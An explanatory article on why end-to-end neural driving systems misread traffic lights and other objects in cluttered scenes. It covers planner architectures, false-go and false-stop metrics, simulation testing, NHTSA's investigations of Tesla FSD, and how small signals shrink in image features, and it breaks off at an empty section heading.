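# How end-to-end driving systems misread traffic lights and other objects in cluttered scenes

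## How a learned driving system gets from camera images to a decision to stop or go

An end-to-end driving system is a neural network that turns camera images, sometimes together with other sensor data, into a path for a car to follow. Engineers train the network as one piece, mostly on recordings of people driving, until its paths resemble the human ones. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, traces the idea to ALVINN, a small network that in 1988 produced steering commands from a camera and a laser range finder. Carmakers now sell cars that run on such networks.

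Traffic lights are difficult for this kind of system because each light takes up very little of the image, its colour changes in an instant, and a busy junction may show six lights when only one applies. The network often has no output that shows which light it based its decision on, so a person who sees the car drive through a red light may be able to tell little about why it did.

Suppose a car is waiting in a left-turn lane under a red arrow. Two lights beside the arrow, for straight-ahead traffic, are green, and so is a light at the next junction. A light facing a side street is red. The car should wait because only the red arrow is the relevant signal, meaning the one that governs the movement the car is about to make. The other four lights are distractors, which resemble the relevant signal but should not change the decision. Three of the five lights are green, so a system that went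 by the overall colour of the scene would drive off. A system that followed the side-street light would correctly wait while that light was red, but would turn into the crossing traffic when it changed to green.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

The older way to build a self-driving car is modular. One program detects the traffic lights, another tracks them from frame to frame, another assigns each light to a lane, and a planning program applies the rules. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists what the perception side has to determine for each light: where it is, how its head is laid out, which state it shows, whether that reading holds steady over time, and whether the light matters to this car. In the left-turn example, the perception programs would produce a table of the five lights with a position, a colour and a lane for each, and the planning program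 would apply a rule to stop if the light for the car's own lane is red.

An engineer can read that table after something goes wrong to find the module at fault. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) describe this as a major advantage of the modular design in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*. Their example is Stanley, which won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles and had around thirty modules in six layers.

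The drawback is that later modules cannot recover information that an earlier one leaves out of its output. Tampuu and colleagues describe detectors that reduce each vehicle to a three-dimensional box and often discard the uncertainty of the detection. A detector that rated red only slightly more likely than green would pass on just "red". Each module also has its own objective, so a detector is rewarded for finding all objects, whether or not they are near or relevant. Chen and colleagues note that errors can compound as they pass from one module to the next.

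The stages of an end-to-end system pass each other features, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning nobody fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues define such systems as "fully differentiable programs" that turn raw sensor data into a plan or control commands. "Differentiable" means that training can use calculus to work out how much each adjustable number in the network contributed to the error in the final path, and then adjust them all. The network can therefore use cues that no engineer listed. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a hidden car at night whose headlights reflect off other objects. But because the system has few intermediate outputs, it is hard to trace an error to its origin.

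Chen and colleagues stress that an end-to-end system can have intermediate outputs, much like a modular one, as long as engineers optimise all its parts together.

### From pixels to a path

*Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. An encoder turns the image from each of several cameras into a coarser grid of features, where each cell holds a list of numbers that summarise a patch of the image. The network then combines the features from all the cameras into bird's-eye-view features, an internal grid of the road as seen from above. Some designs instead use a list of tokens, each a vector that represents an object or a region. A traffic light fits rather badly into a bird's-eye grid because it hangs over the road and matters for its colour, not for the ground it covers.

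Beside the planner, many systems have auxiliary heads. These are extra outputs, such as a vehicle detector or a lane map, that engineers add in order to shape the shared features. The training error is then a sum:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{plan}} + \sum_k \lambda_k L_k$$

Here $L_{\text{plan}}$ is the error of the planned path, $L_k$ is the error of auxiliary head $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is a weight that the engineers choose. If a head has to locate vehicles, training pushes the features to encode vehicle positions. UniAD, a research system, has heads for detection, tracking, mapping, motion forecasting and occupancy (which parts of space are full). VAD, another research system, has three heads, and BEV-Planner has none. Traffic lights are not listed as an auxiliary task for any of the conventional planners in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, so they add such training to existing planners.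 A network without a traffic light head can still learn about lights, but only to the extent that doing so reduces $L_{\text{plan}}$.

The last part is the planner. As *SparseDriveV2* (2026) sets out, its output is a list of waypoints at fixed time steps,

$$\tau = \{(x_t, y_t)\}_{t=1}^{T},$$

where $(x_t, y_t)$ is the car's future position measured from where it is now, and $T$ is the number of steps. The words "stop" and "go" appear nowhere in this. A decision to wait is a path whose points all sit near $(0,0)$. A decision to go is a path whose points run out across the stop line.

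Most such systems learn by behaviour cloning, which means copying human drivers. Training minimises the average of $\ell(\pi_\theta(s), a)$, where $s$ is what the sensors recorded, $a$ is what the human driver did, $\pi_\theta(s)$ is what the network produces, and $\ell$ measures the distance between the two. In the left-turn example, the recording shows five lights and a driver who waited, but nothing in it marks the arrow as the reason. Any cue that reliably accompanies waiting will lower the error just as well, so the network can learn that cue as a shortcut.

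### Attention

At several points in this chain the network has to combine many pieces of information into one, and the usual tool is attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes itself. It starts from a query $q$, a vector that stands for what one part of the network needs. Each of the $n$ tokens supplies a key $k_j$, to compare with the query, and a value $v_j$, the content to pass on. With $d$ as the length of the query and key vectors:

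$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad h = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j v_j$$

The model scores each token by how well its key matches the query, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and averages the values with those weights.

*One Perception, All Maneuvers* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a traffic-light model in which this step is easy to follow. The model takes a front-camera image and outputs a colour and a stop-or-go label for each of four movements (straight, left, right and U-turn). A planner could use these outputs, but the model isn't itself a driving system. A detector draws a box around each light and makes one token per box, and another token summarises the whole scene. Four learned queries, one per movement, attend to all the tokens.

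In the left-turn example, the left-turn query should put nearly all its weight on the red arrow. Suppose, with made-up numbers and ignoring the scene token, that the arrow scores 2 and each of the other four lights scores 1. The arrow then gets a weight of about 0.40 and the others about 0.15 each, so about 60% of the average comes from lights that are irrelevant to the turn.

### Planner families

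Planners differ in how they produce the path. Regression planners compute a single path directly; *LADY* (2025) puts UniAD in this group. Diffusion planners start from random noise and refine it step by step into a path, as *DriveFine* (2026) describes. DiffusionDrive is the standard example. Trajectory-scoring planners give each candidate path $\tau$ a score $s(\tau, o_t)$ based on the current sensor data $o_t$, then pick the path with the highest score. DrivoR, for example, chooses among 64 candidates. Vision-language-action planners build on a language model that also takes images, and many output a line or two of reasoning along with the path.

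The groups overlap (Alpamayo, a vision-language-action planner, uses diffusion to produce its path), but the differences can matter at a red light. If the training data contain both waiting and going for scenes that the features do not distinguish, a regression planner that minimises average error will tend towards something in between, so the car creeps forward. A scoring planner has to choose one candidate or the other. Its scorer can also include compliance with traffic rules, but that helps only if information about the light reaches the scorer.

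### Systems on the road

Tesla's FSD (Full Self-Driving) is driver-assistance software that still needs a person watching the road. Version 12 arrived as a beta in January 2024, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Version 12* (2024). Its release notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, describe a "single end-to-end neural network" for city streets that replaces more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in a demonstration reported by InsideEVs that version 12 has no line of code for roundabouts. Presumably it has none for red arrows either. However, Fortune (2025) reports that the change to a fully end-to-end network came only at the end of September 2024.

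Tesla began rolling out version 15 of FSD on 21 November 2026 and says that it upgrades "every part of the end-to-end driving network". *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that a generated video of the surroundings has replaced the on-screen drawing of the cars, lanes and objects that the software had detected. This matters to anybody trying to diagnose an error, because the old drawing gave some indication of what the software had detected, although it didn't prove that the planner had used a displayed object.

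On 20 May 2024, the Chinese carmaker XPENG announced what it called China's first mass-produced end-to-end driving model (XPENG, 2024). It consists of three networks: XNet for perception, XPlanner for planning and control, and XBrain, a language model that handles the text on road signs, among other things. In the announcement, XPENG does not say whether it trains the three jointly, which the definition by Chen and colleagues would require. Its later robotaxi uses a camera-only vision-language-action model, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Xpeng unveils mass-produced Level 4 robo-taxi built on GX platform in Guangzhou*.

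Wayve, a start-up, describes its system as a single network for the entire driving task. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is known for the opposite approach, but it disclosed in late 2025 that its commercial fleet also runs on a model trained end to end, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The model has three modules: an encoder that fuses sensor data into objects, a vision-language model, and a decoder that picks the action. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says that "end-to-end" describes a training strategy, not an architecture. Waymo's engineers can check the encoder's objects against what was in the scene. A system described as end-to-end therefore may or may not have a traffic-light output that people can inspect.

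### Four errors that look the same from outside

Suppose the car in the left-turn lane rolls forward under its red arrow. At least four different faults would produce exactly that.

A red arrow covers only a few pixels, so no usable trace of it may remain once the model has converted the camera images into a grid of features. In the benchmark of Zou and colleagues, a movement with no signal of its own gets the colour "none", which counts as go. That is reasonable for the many right turns that have no light, but a model that loses a red arrow also outputs "none" and treats the turn as permitted.

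The features can also contain the light with the wrong colour or shape, so that the red arrow is encoded as a green one, or as a round red light for the lanes going straight. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this in CARLA, a driving simulator. ORION, a vision-language-action planner, mentioned the traffic light in 99–100% of its reasoning texts at 10 to 20 metres, but got the colour right in only 54–70% of cases.

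The third possibility is a failure of signal assignment, the step that matches each light to the lane or movement it governs. The network identifies every colour correctly but applies a straight-ahead green to the left turn. When Zou and colleagues made their labels, they had to exclude lights for adjacent lanes and distant junctions, the same kinds of lights that surround the car in the left-turn example.

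Last, the network may have correct information that the light for its movement is red and still plan a path across the stop line. *DriveZero* (2026) measures this fault fairly cleanly because its planner received the state of the light as an input, attached to each segment of the map, which leaves little room for the other three faults. The planner still had a red-light violation rate of 3.88% in scenes where the recorded human driver had complied. Adding a training reward for respecting red lights lowered the rate to 2.03%, but all six of the benchmark's overall scores also fell, since the benchmark does not count red-light violations.

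A vision-language-action planner's text can be poor evidence of how it made a decision, even when the text says "red" and the car goes. Nguyen and colleagues tested ORION on an empty road with a green light, replacing its text with text that had earlier accompanied braking. This shortened the planned distance over three seconds by 0.437 metres on average. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.429 metres, and the single word "depicts" repeated shortened it by 0.846 metres. The text affected ORION's path but its meaning did not, so the text is close to no evidence about ORION's decision. Alpamayo 1.5's text is some evidence about its decision, because text about a pedestrian or a car ahead made it plan shorter paths and text about accelerating made it plan longer ones. The sizes of those effects are probably upper bounds, because Alpamayo learned from real footage and CARLA's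 images are unlike it.

### False go and false stop

The four faults differ in cause, and their consequences fall into two kinds. A false go treats a movement as permitted when the signal forbids it. A false stop treats a movement as forbidden when the signal permits it. Zou and colleagues define both as rates:

$$\text{false-go rate} = \frac{\text{movements that must stop but get the output "go"}}{\text{all movements that must stop}}$$

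$$\text{false-stop rate} = \frac{\text{movements that may go but get the output "stop"}}{\text{all movements that may go}}$$

The separate denominators matter a lot. The table shows results for four of the models Zou and colleagues compared. The first three are general-purpose image networks.

| Model | Stop-or-go accuracy | False-go rate | False-stop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 89.8% | 32.2% | 3.4% |
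| ViT-B/16 | 90.5% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| Swin-Tiny | 92.7% | 18.3% | 3.9% |
| Zou and colleagues' model | 93.6% | 13.7% | 4.2% |

ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 have nearly the same accuracy, but ResNet-18 gives a false go twice as often. These figures imply that only about 24% of the movements in the test were forbidden, so a model that always answered "go" would be right 76% of the time, with a false-go rate of 100%. Even the best model in the table labels roughly one in seven forbidden movements as permitted.

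Measuring these rates requires a "go" or "stop" output. If a planner outputs only waypoints, the tester has to supply a rule, such as counting a path as "go" if it crosses the stop line within a few seconds. The measured rate will depend somewhat on the rule.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the planned path with a recorded human drive, so the plan does not affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the system drives, in simulation or on a road, and the scene responds. The difference matters because, as Tampuu and colleagues explain, a car's outputs change what its cameras then record and may lead it into situations absent from its training data.

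Suppose the recorded driver in the left-turn example waits for twenty seconds and the network plans to creep forward by half a metre. In an open-loop test, this counts as a half-metre error, but the car is back at the driver's recorded position in the next frame, so the movement doesn't accumulate. In a closed-loop test, the car carries out each plan and keeps creeping until it is past the line, perhaps with the arrow out of the camera's view.

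Zhang and colleagues class three common benchmarks, nuScenes and the two versions of NAVSIM, as open-loop. On nuScenes they report distance from the human path and collision rate, neither of which shows whether a car ran a red light on an empty road. The second version of NAVSIM scores traffic-light compliance and adds a second stage to imitate how errors build up. Bench2Drive, which runs in the CARLA simulator, is closed-loop.

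The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same planner. In Zhang and colleagues' NAVSIM results, DrivoR's traffic-light compliance is 100% in the first stage and 98.6% in the second. *LaWanle* (2026) ran DrivoR and other planners in closed loop on a simulation benchmark named Odyssey. The models for which it counted red lights, including DrivoR, each ran between 32% (18 of 57) and 59% (32 of 54) of the red lights they met.

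The gap is too large to be due to chance, even with only one run per model, but closed-loop testing may not explain all of it. The scenes and images also differ. The denominators probably do too, because Odyssey's figure counts only red lights, while NAVSIM's probably includes scenes without one, which are very unlikely to fail the compliance check.

Closed-loop simulation may not settle the question either. *LaWanle* notes that HUGSIM, another simulator, has no traffic-light state in any of its 436 scenarios, and that AlpaSim maps traffic lights in 10 of its 433 scenes. Chen and colleagues add that a system's behavior in simulation does not necessarily carry over to real roads, where tests are costly and risky.

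## Failures recorded on public roads

Much of what the public knows about red-light errors on real roads comes from one investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA opened it on 7 October 2025, after complaints, press articles and crash reports about Teslas that broke traffic laws with Full Self-Driving (FSD) switched on. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. The case, PE25012, is a preliminary evaluation, which is the first step before NHTSA can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management.

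### The 58 reports

NHTSA started from 58 reports: 44 complaints from owners, 11 crash reports and 3 press articles. Fourteen of the 58 involved a crash, with 23 people injured and no deaths. The 11 crash reports came from Tesla, because a standing order requires carmakers to report crashes to NHTSA if a driver-assistance system was active at or shortly before impact.

Most of the reports fall into three groups.

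| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports | Press articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not stop, or stay stopped, for a red light, or displayed the wrong signal state | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered opposing lanes, or tried to turn the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight on from a turn-only lane, or turned from a lane for going straight | 6 | 4 | 1 |

A report can count in more than one row, so the crash reports in the table add up to 12 although NHTSA lists only 11.

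NHTSA gives no cause for these failures. Its main concern at this stage is whether FSD makes some moves so unexpectedly that the driver has no chance to step in. Tesla classifies FSD as Level 2, an industry category in which the driver remains responsible for obeying the law.

It is also unclear how many of the 58 reports concern an end-to-end system. The investigation covers both "FSD (Beta)" and "FSD (Supervised)", Tesla's names for successive versions, and the opening document does not give software versions for individual incidents. Tesla moved to an end-to-end network during 2024, so an incident from 2025 probably involved one, while an older incident may not have. Judging by the web addresses in NHTSA's list, at least two of the three press articles date from 2025: a comparison of Tesla and Waymo in Business Insider (May) and a test drive in Forbes (June).

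### Red lights, and the intersection in Joppa

The 18 complaints and one article about red lights variously allege that the car did not stay stopped for the whole red light, that it did not stop fully, or that FSD did not detect the signal correctly and show its true state on the display. NHTSA doesn't give separate numbers for these, so outsiders can't tell how many owners saw a wrong colour. That number would help locate the fault. A display that shows green at a red light is some evidence that the system misread the light. If the display correctly shows red and the car drives on, the fault more likely lies later, in matching the light to the lane or in planning. Neither observation is conclusive, since the planner may not use what the display shows.

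In each of the six crash reports, a Tesla with FSD active approached a red light, continued into the intersection and collided with other vehicles there. Four of the crashes caused injuries. According to NHTSA, in at least some of the incidents the car appeared to have come to a complete stop before entering the intersection.

If the car in the left-turn example stops properly at its red arrow and then sets off while the arrow is still red, the stop is only weak evidence that the system registered the signal, because the car may have stopped for another car ahead. Several problems after the stop could explain why it set off. The car may have halted so close to the line that the arrow left the camera's view. The system may have applied the next lane's green light to its own lane, followed other cars that were moving off, or planned a bad path despite having the right information. NHTSA's description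 of the crashes is consistent with all of these explanations.

NHTSA worked with the Maryland Transportation Authority and the State Police and learned of several incidents at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. It took this as a sign that the problem "may be repeatable". If FSD ran red lights at random, several reports from one intersection would be surprising, given how many intersections the country has. Something about the place probably contributed, such as where the lights hang, a second set of lights nearby, a map error or the way traffic moves there. The reports may also cluster because the local police were paying attention, or because the same few owners drive through Joppa every day.

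NHTSA adds that it "understands" that Tesla has since taken action to address the issue at Joppa, but it does not describe the action. If Tesla corrected the map and the incidents stopped, the map was probably part of the cause. If Tesla instead retrained the network on recordings from the intersection, the fault more likely lay in what the network had learned. Either fix could work at Joppa and leave the same error at other intersections with a similar layout.

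### What NHTSA asked Tesla

On 3 December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 press articles. These 80 reports cover every type of violation, not just red lights.

News reports have slightly misstated the increase. Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026) puts it at 60%, but a rise from 58 to 80 is 38%. An Associated Press report carried by CKOM compares the 62 complaints with the earlier 58 incidents, which also included crash reports and articles. Complaints alone rose from 44 to 62 in eight weeks. Some of that rise may reflect more errors or more driving, and some probably came from owners who wrote in after reading about the investigation.

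The questions themselves are good ones for anybody interested in causes, because they separate faults that look the same from outside. For each crash, NHTSA wants a timeline that begins 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla has to state how the system classified the signals facing the car or along its path, whether this was accurate and whether it conflicted with the map. It also has to give what the display showed and what movement and lane the system had planned. With all of that in hand, an investigator could tell a light that the system misread from one that it read correctly and then disobeyed. (A later section deals with how to find the stage that failed.)

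Other questions cover how FSD resolves conflicts between map and cameras, whether the display and the plan can be inconsistent, and what Tesla believes the causes are. Even full answers may not explain the car's behavior, because the traffic-light state that Tesla can report for an end-to-end system isn't necessarily the information the system used to control the car.

Tesla was slow to answer NHTSA's questions. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla still had 8,313 records to review by hand on 12 January 2026 because its keyword searches for traffic violations had returned many unrelated items. It could review about 300 records a day, and it expected to answer the detailed questions on each incident at a rate of ten incidents a week.

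In its February 2026 memo, NHTSA then extended the deadline for vehicle logs and video to 9 March. In its memo of 4 March 2026, it extended the deadline for Tesla's own tests and software changes to 13 April, and NHTSA and Tesla agreed to limit that material to FSD (Supervised). This excludes the Beta versions, so anything NHTSA learns about Tesla's tests and fixes will concern the newer software.

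The last of these extensions, in NHTSA's memo of 20 March 2026, gave Tesla until 17 April to complete the crash timelines. For incidents without the agreed data, Tesla was to supply a written narrative instead, so there may never be measurements of what the system perceived in those crashes.

The case was still a preliminary evaluation at that point. In April, Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that NHTSA and Tesla had held a series of meetings about the case in recent months. Electrek obtained the notes of two meetings from early February, but their entire content was redacted. NHTSA does not appear to have upgraded the case, closed it or obtained a recall since then, but this is less certain than the dates above.

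Tesla did not immediately respond to Reuters when the investigation opened, although it issued an update to FSD that same week. According to the report carried by CKOM, Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene. That argument is about responsibility and doesn't explain why a car that had stopped at a red light would start moving again.

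### Accounts from owners and journalists

Individual complaints are more detailed than NHTSA's totals, but nobody has verified most of them. A driver in Houston told NHTSA in 2024 that FSD "is not recognizing traffic signals", so that the car went through red lights and stopped at green ones. Carrier Management quotes the driver as also claiming that Tesla staff had seen the problem on a test drive. A planner biased towards going would run red lights but rarely stop at green ones, so if the account is accurate, the two errors together suggest a system that misreads colours or obeys the wrong light. But "not recognizing" is the driver's own explanation, and without the month or the software version, it's unclear whether the car was running an end-to-end network.

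In the Tesla owners' forum thread *North Phoenix-area FSD testers, try this?*, phxazcraig describes two drives toward the same Phoenix intersection using version 12.5.4.1 of FSD. Both times, the light turned yellow and then red, the car did not slow down, and the driver braked hard. Once the car had stopped, its display correctly showed all three of the intersection's lights as red. The post is undated, but version 12.5.4.1 dates from the period when Tesla described its city-street software as end-to-end.

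The driver looked at the display only after stopping, so the system may have recognised the red lights late rather than detected them in time and failed to respond. The driver's theory was that a mapping error led the car to treat the lights as belonging to a side road. FSD might also have braked at the last second if the driver had not intervened, as the driver acknowledged. The light is almost always green and changes only when a truck comes out of a quarry or a landfill, so few people would have the chance to see the error.

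In a reply in the same thread, a Tesla owner in Prescott, Arizona, says their car would stop on a fork that has no traffic light when the light on the parallel street was red. If the account is right, this is a clear example of a signal assignment error. However, it is one owner's anecdote and gives no date or version, and the owner thinks Tesla has since fixed the problem.

A complaint reposted in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11703475* (2025) involves two red lights in a row. According to the owner, a 2026 Model Y stopped on 19 November 2025 at the first light, about 100 feet before a junction, then sped through both that light and the one at the junction and turned right. The complaint does not mention FSD, so it is not certain that a system fault was involved. If FSD was driving, one guess is that it treated the first light as the place to turn right on red after a full stop, which is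 legal in most of the United States, although the turn was at the second light. The car would have behaved the same way if it had responded to some other light that was green.

*Tesla FSD gets worse at driving, NHTSA opens new investigation* (2025) reports that one of the red-light incidents in NHTSA's file happened during a test by Business Insider. An incident with a reporter in the car is better evidence than an owner's recollection, and the 2025 date suggests the car was running an end-to-end version. But a reporter cannot observe the network's internal features, so a road test can establish that the car ran the light but not why.

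### Objects taken for signals

The best-explained of these cases was harmless. In 2021, a Tesla Model 3 driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, on a highway at more than 80 miles per hour when the display showed traffic lights that seemed to fly out of the truck ahead, one after another. Futurism's *Watch Tesla Autopilot Get Bamboozled by a Truck Hauling Traffic Lights* (2021) reports that the driver later posted a second video, which showed that the truck was carrying switched-off traffic lights.

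The detector correctly identified the objects as traffic lights, but the software failed to register that they were cargo. The endless trail on the display presumably resulted from the same mistake, since a program that treats traffic lights as stationary will keep placing new ones along the road as the truck moves forward.

The car never seemed to brake hard, so the display error did not lead to dangerous driving. That could be because the lights were dark or the software gave little weight to signals on a highway. The mathematician Max Little guessed at the time that the training data didn't include this situation. This is plausible, but the video can't confirm it.

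Futurism also mentions a Tesla that mistook a stop sign printed on a billboard for a real one. The article doesn't date the incident, but it must have happened by 2021. A printed sign may be a harder distractor than lights on a truck because it has the right colours and shape and stays still beside the road. Only its size, position and the rest of the billboard distinguish it from a real sign.

Both cases happened well before version 12, so neither involved what Tesla calls its end-to-end network. They show that a camera-based detector can identify a signal correctly and still be wrong about whether it applies. It is hard to say whether an end-to-end system would do better. It could learn from human drivers, who don't brake for a lorry carrying traffic lights, but only if its training recordings contain enough such scenes.

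### Vehicles that the system missed

NHTSA opened a separate investigation of FSD, PE24031, in October 2024 after crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a stage that typically precedes a recall. While reviewing Tesla's answers, NHTSA found more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path", according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

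This is the most direct official statement that FSD failed to perceive something. NHTSA describes a failure in poor visibility, in which glare or dust degraded the camera images and the system did not notice or did not warn the driver in time. That doesn't show that clutter was to blame, since a system that misses a car in glare may still detect it in heavy traffic on a clear day. NHTSA gives no dates for the additional crashes, so it is unclear whether they involved an end-to-end version. The one fatal crash on its original list, from November 2023, came before version 12.

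The upgraded case, EA26002, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. It was still in progress in August 2026, when Tesla asked for more time to answer new questions, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

A more recent crash did happen in a cluttered scene. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, past cones, flares and emergency lights, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends stresses that investigators have not confirmed this, and the police have not released the car's model or software version. If FSD was active, it was probably an end-to-end version, given the date. There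 is no evidence so far for any particular cause, including the possibility that the flashing lights hid the patrol car from the system.

### Stop signs, school buses and school zones

At least one death has followed a missed stop sign. On 6 July 2025, a 2019 Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and killed Stephen Field, the 82-year-old driver of another car. Local news treated the crash as ordinary human error. In September 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) matched it to a report that Tesla had filed with NHTSA, which lists the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". Tesla redacted some of the fields, and Lambert's headline does not specify whether the system was FSD or Autopilot. NHTSA counted no deaths when it opened PE25012 three months after the crash, so this crash was presumably not among the 58 reports.

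No cause is on record in this case. The system may have missed the sign, or detected it and planned badly. The driver may also have been pressing the accelerator, which NHTSA asks about in its questions on other crashes.

School zones are a subtler problem because the lower limit typically applies only at certain times, and the sign may look much the same when it is not in force. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless robotaxis exceeded posted limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents and no crashes. The evidence so far is the petition and three videos. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition or determined whether the cars overlooked a sign.

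Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses that had extended their stop-sign arms, which require other traffic to wait. The company filed a voluntary recall within weeks, according to Electrek. Waymo's model is trained end to end, but the recall doesn't show whether the cars missed the arm or detected it and drove past anyway.

Nearly all of the cases above involve Tesla, but this is weak evidence that its system is worse than others. Tesla has millions of equipped cars, and their owners can complain to NHTSA, a US regulator. NHTSA's files won't cover incidents in China involving XPENG's customers or Baidu's robotaxis.

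### Why these counts are not failure rates

Calculating FSD's false-go rate at red lights requires the number it approached and the number it ran, or would have run if the driver had not intervened. Neither number is public, and the number of approaches is missing altogether. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles, days and trips driven with FSD on, but not for the number of signals the cars approached. Miles are a poor substitute, because a hundred miles of freeway may have no traffic lights while one mile downtown may have ten. Without the number of approaches, several incidents at Joppa could mean that FSD failed there on one approach in ten or one in ten thousand.

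The count of red lights run is just as unreliable. If FSD met one red light every ten miles (a made-up figure), it would have met 800 million over the 8 billion miles that Tesla claims, according to Electrek. The roughly 25 red-light reports from October 2025 would then amount to one error per 32 million red lights, which is not believable. The planners that *LaWanle* tested in simulation ran at least 32% of the red lights they met. FSD is surely much better than that, but a gap this large mostly reflects differences in reporting, because drivers who brake in time usually don't report the error.

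The crash-reporting order doesn't fill the gap. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained in June 2026 that it does not require companies to report fleet sizes, miles driven or traffic violations that end without a crash (Office of Senator Markey (2026)). So a car that runs a red light on an empty road doesn't appear in NHTSA's data unless the owner complains. The senators are long-standing critics of Tesla, but they quote NHTSA's own statement that it has not adjusted the crash data for miles or any other measure of exposure.

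Crash counts can also be incomplete. In the low-visibility case, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. According to the Office of Senator Markey, Tesla's published safety statistics count a crash as involving FSD only if the system was active within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's order uses thirty seconds. Under the five-second rule, a crash would not count as involving FSD if the driver saw the car entering an intersection on red, took over and was hit six seconds later.

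The count could also be too high. NHTSA says only that its 80 reports "may relate" to the alleged defect. An owner may be wrong about whether FSD was on or which light applied, and one event can produce both a complaint and a crash report.

Redaction makes all of this harder to establish. The senators claim that Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds crash details as confidential business information. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported on three more fatal crashes from these filings in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, and raised the same concern about how much the public can learn from the filings. In a report on a red-light crash, the narrative is the part most likely to mention whether the car stopped first, what other traffic was doing and which signals were in view.

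Waymo's record offers a better count because the number of miles driven is known. Electrek cites a peer-reviewed study that found that, over 56.7 million miles with no one at the wheel, Waymo's cars had significantly lower crash rates than human drivers. But a crash rate doesn't measure how often a Waymo car misreads a traffic light, or how often it does so without crashing.

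## How small signals are lost in image features and in training

A planner can respond to a red arrow only if the features still contain it, and the arrow starts out very small. For a camera whose image is $W$ pixels wide and covers a horizontal angle $\theta$, the focal length in pixels is

$$f = \frac{W/2}{\tan(\theta/2)}$$

and an object of width $w$ at distance $Z$ spans $fw/Z$ pixels. A 1,600-pixel-wide camera with a 70-degree view has a focal length of about 1,140 pixels. A traffic light lens 0.3 m across, seen from 100 m, therefore spans $1{,}140 \times 0.3 / 100 \approx 3.4$ pixels.

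The encoder then lowers the resolution. At one-sixteenth resolution, each cell of the feature map represents a block of 16 by 16 pixels, and the lens covers about 9 of those 256 pixels.

| Distance | Lens width in pixels | Lens width in cells | Pixels if the image is first shrunk to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 50 m | 6.8 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 30 m | 11.4 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 20 m | 17.1 | 1.1 | 4.3 |

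The last column matters because research planners often shrink their images. The cameras in the NAVSIM data record images of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. According to *Drive-JEPA* (2026), the planner TransFuser and three later ones combine the front, left and right images into one of 1,024 by 256 pixels, roughly a quarter of the original height.

How far away the system has to read a light depends on speed. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, give the stopping distance as

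$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}} + vL$$

where $v$ is the speed, $a_{\max}$ the strongest braking and $L$ the delay between camera and brakes. With fairly gentle braking of 3 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 seconds, a car at 80 km/h needs about 85 m, where the lens is 4 pixels wide. At 50 km/h it needs about 34 m, where the lens is 10 pixels wide.

A car waiting in the left-turn lane may be only 20 m from its arrow, so the signal's small size explains braking too late better than it explains setting off after a full stop, which NHTSA describes in some of its crash reports. Size could still matter for the waiting car. An arrow needs more pixels than a round light because its shape has to be recognisable as well as its colour, and 4 pixels may not be enough.

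### Pooling and compression

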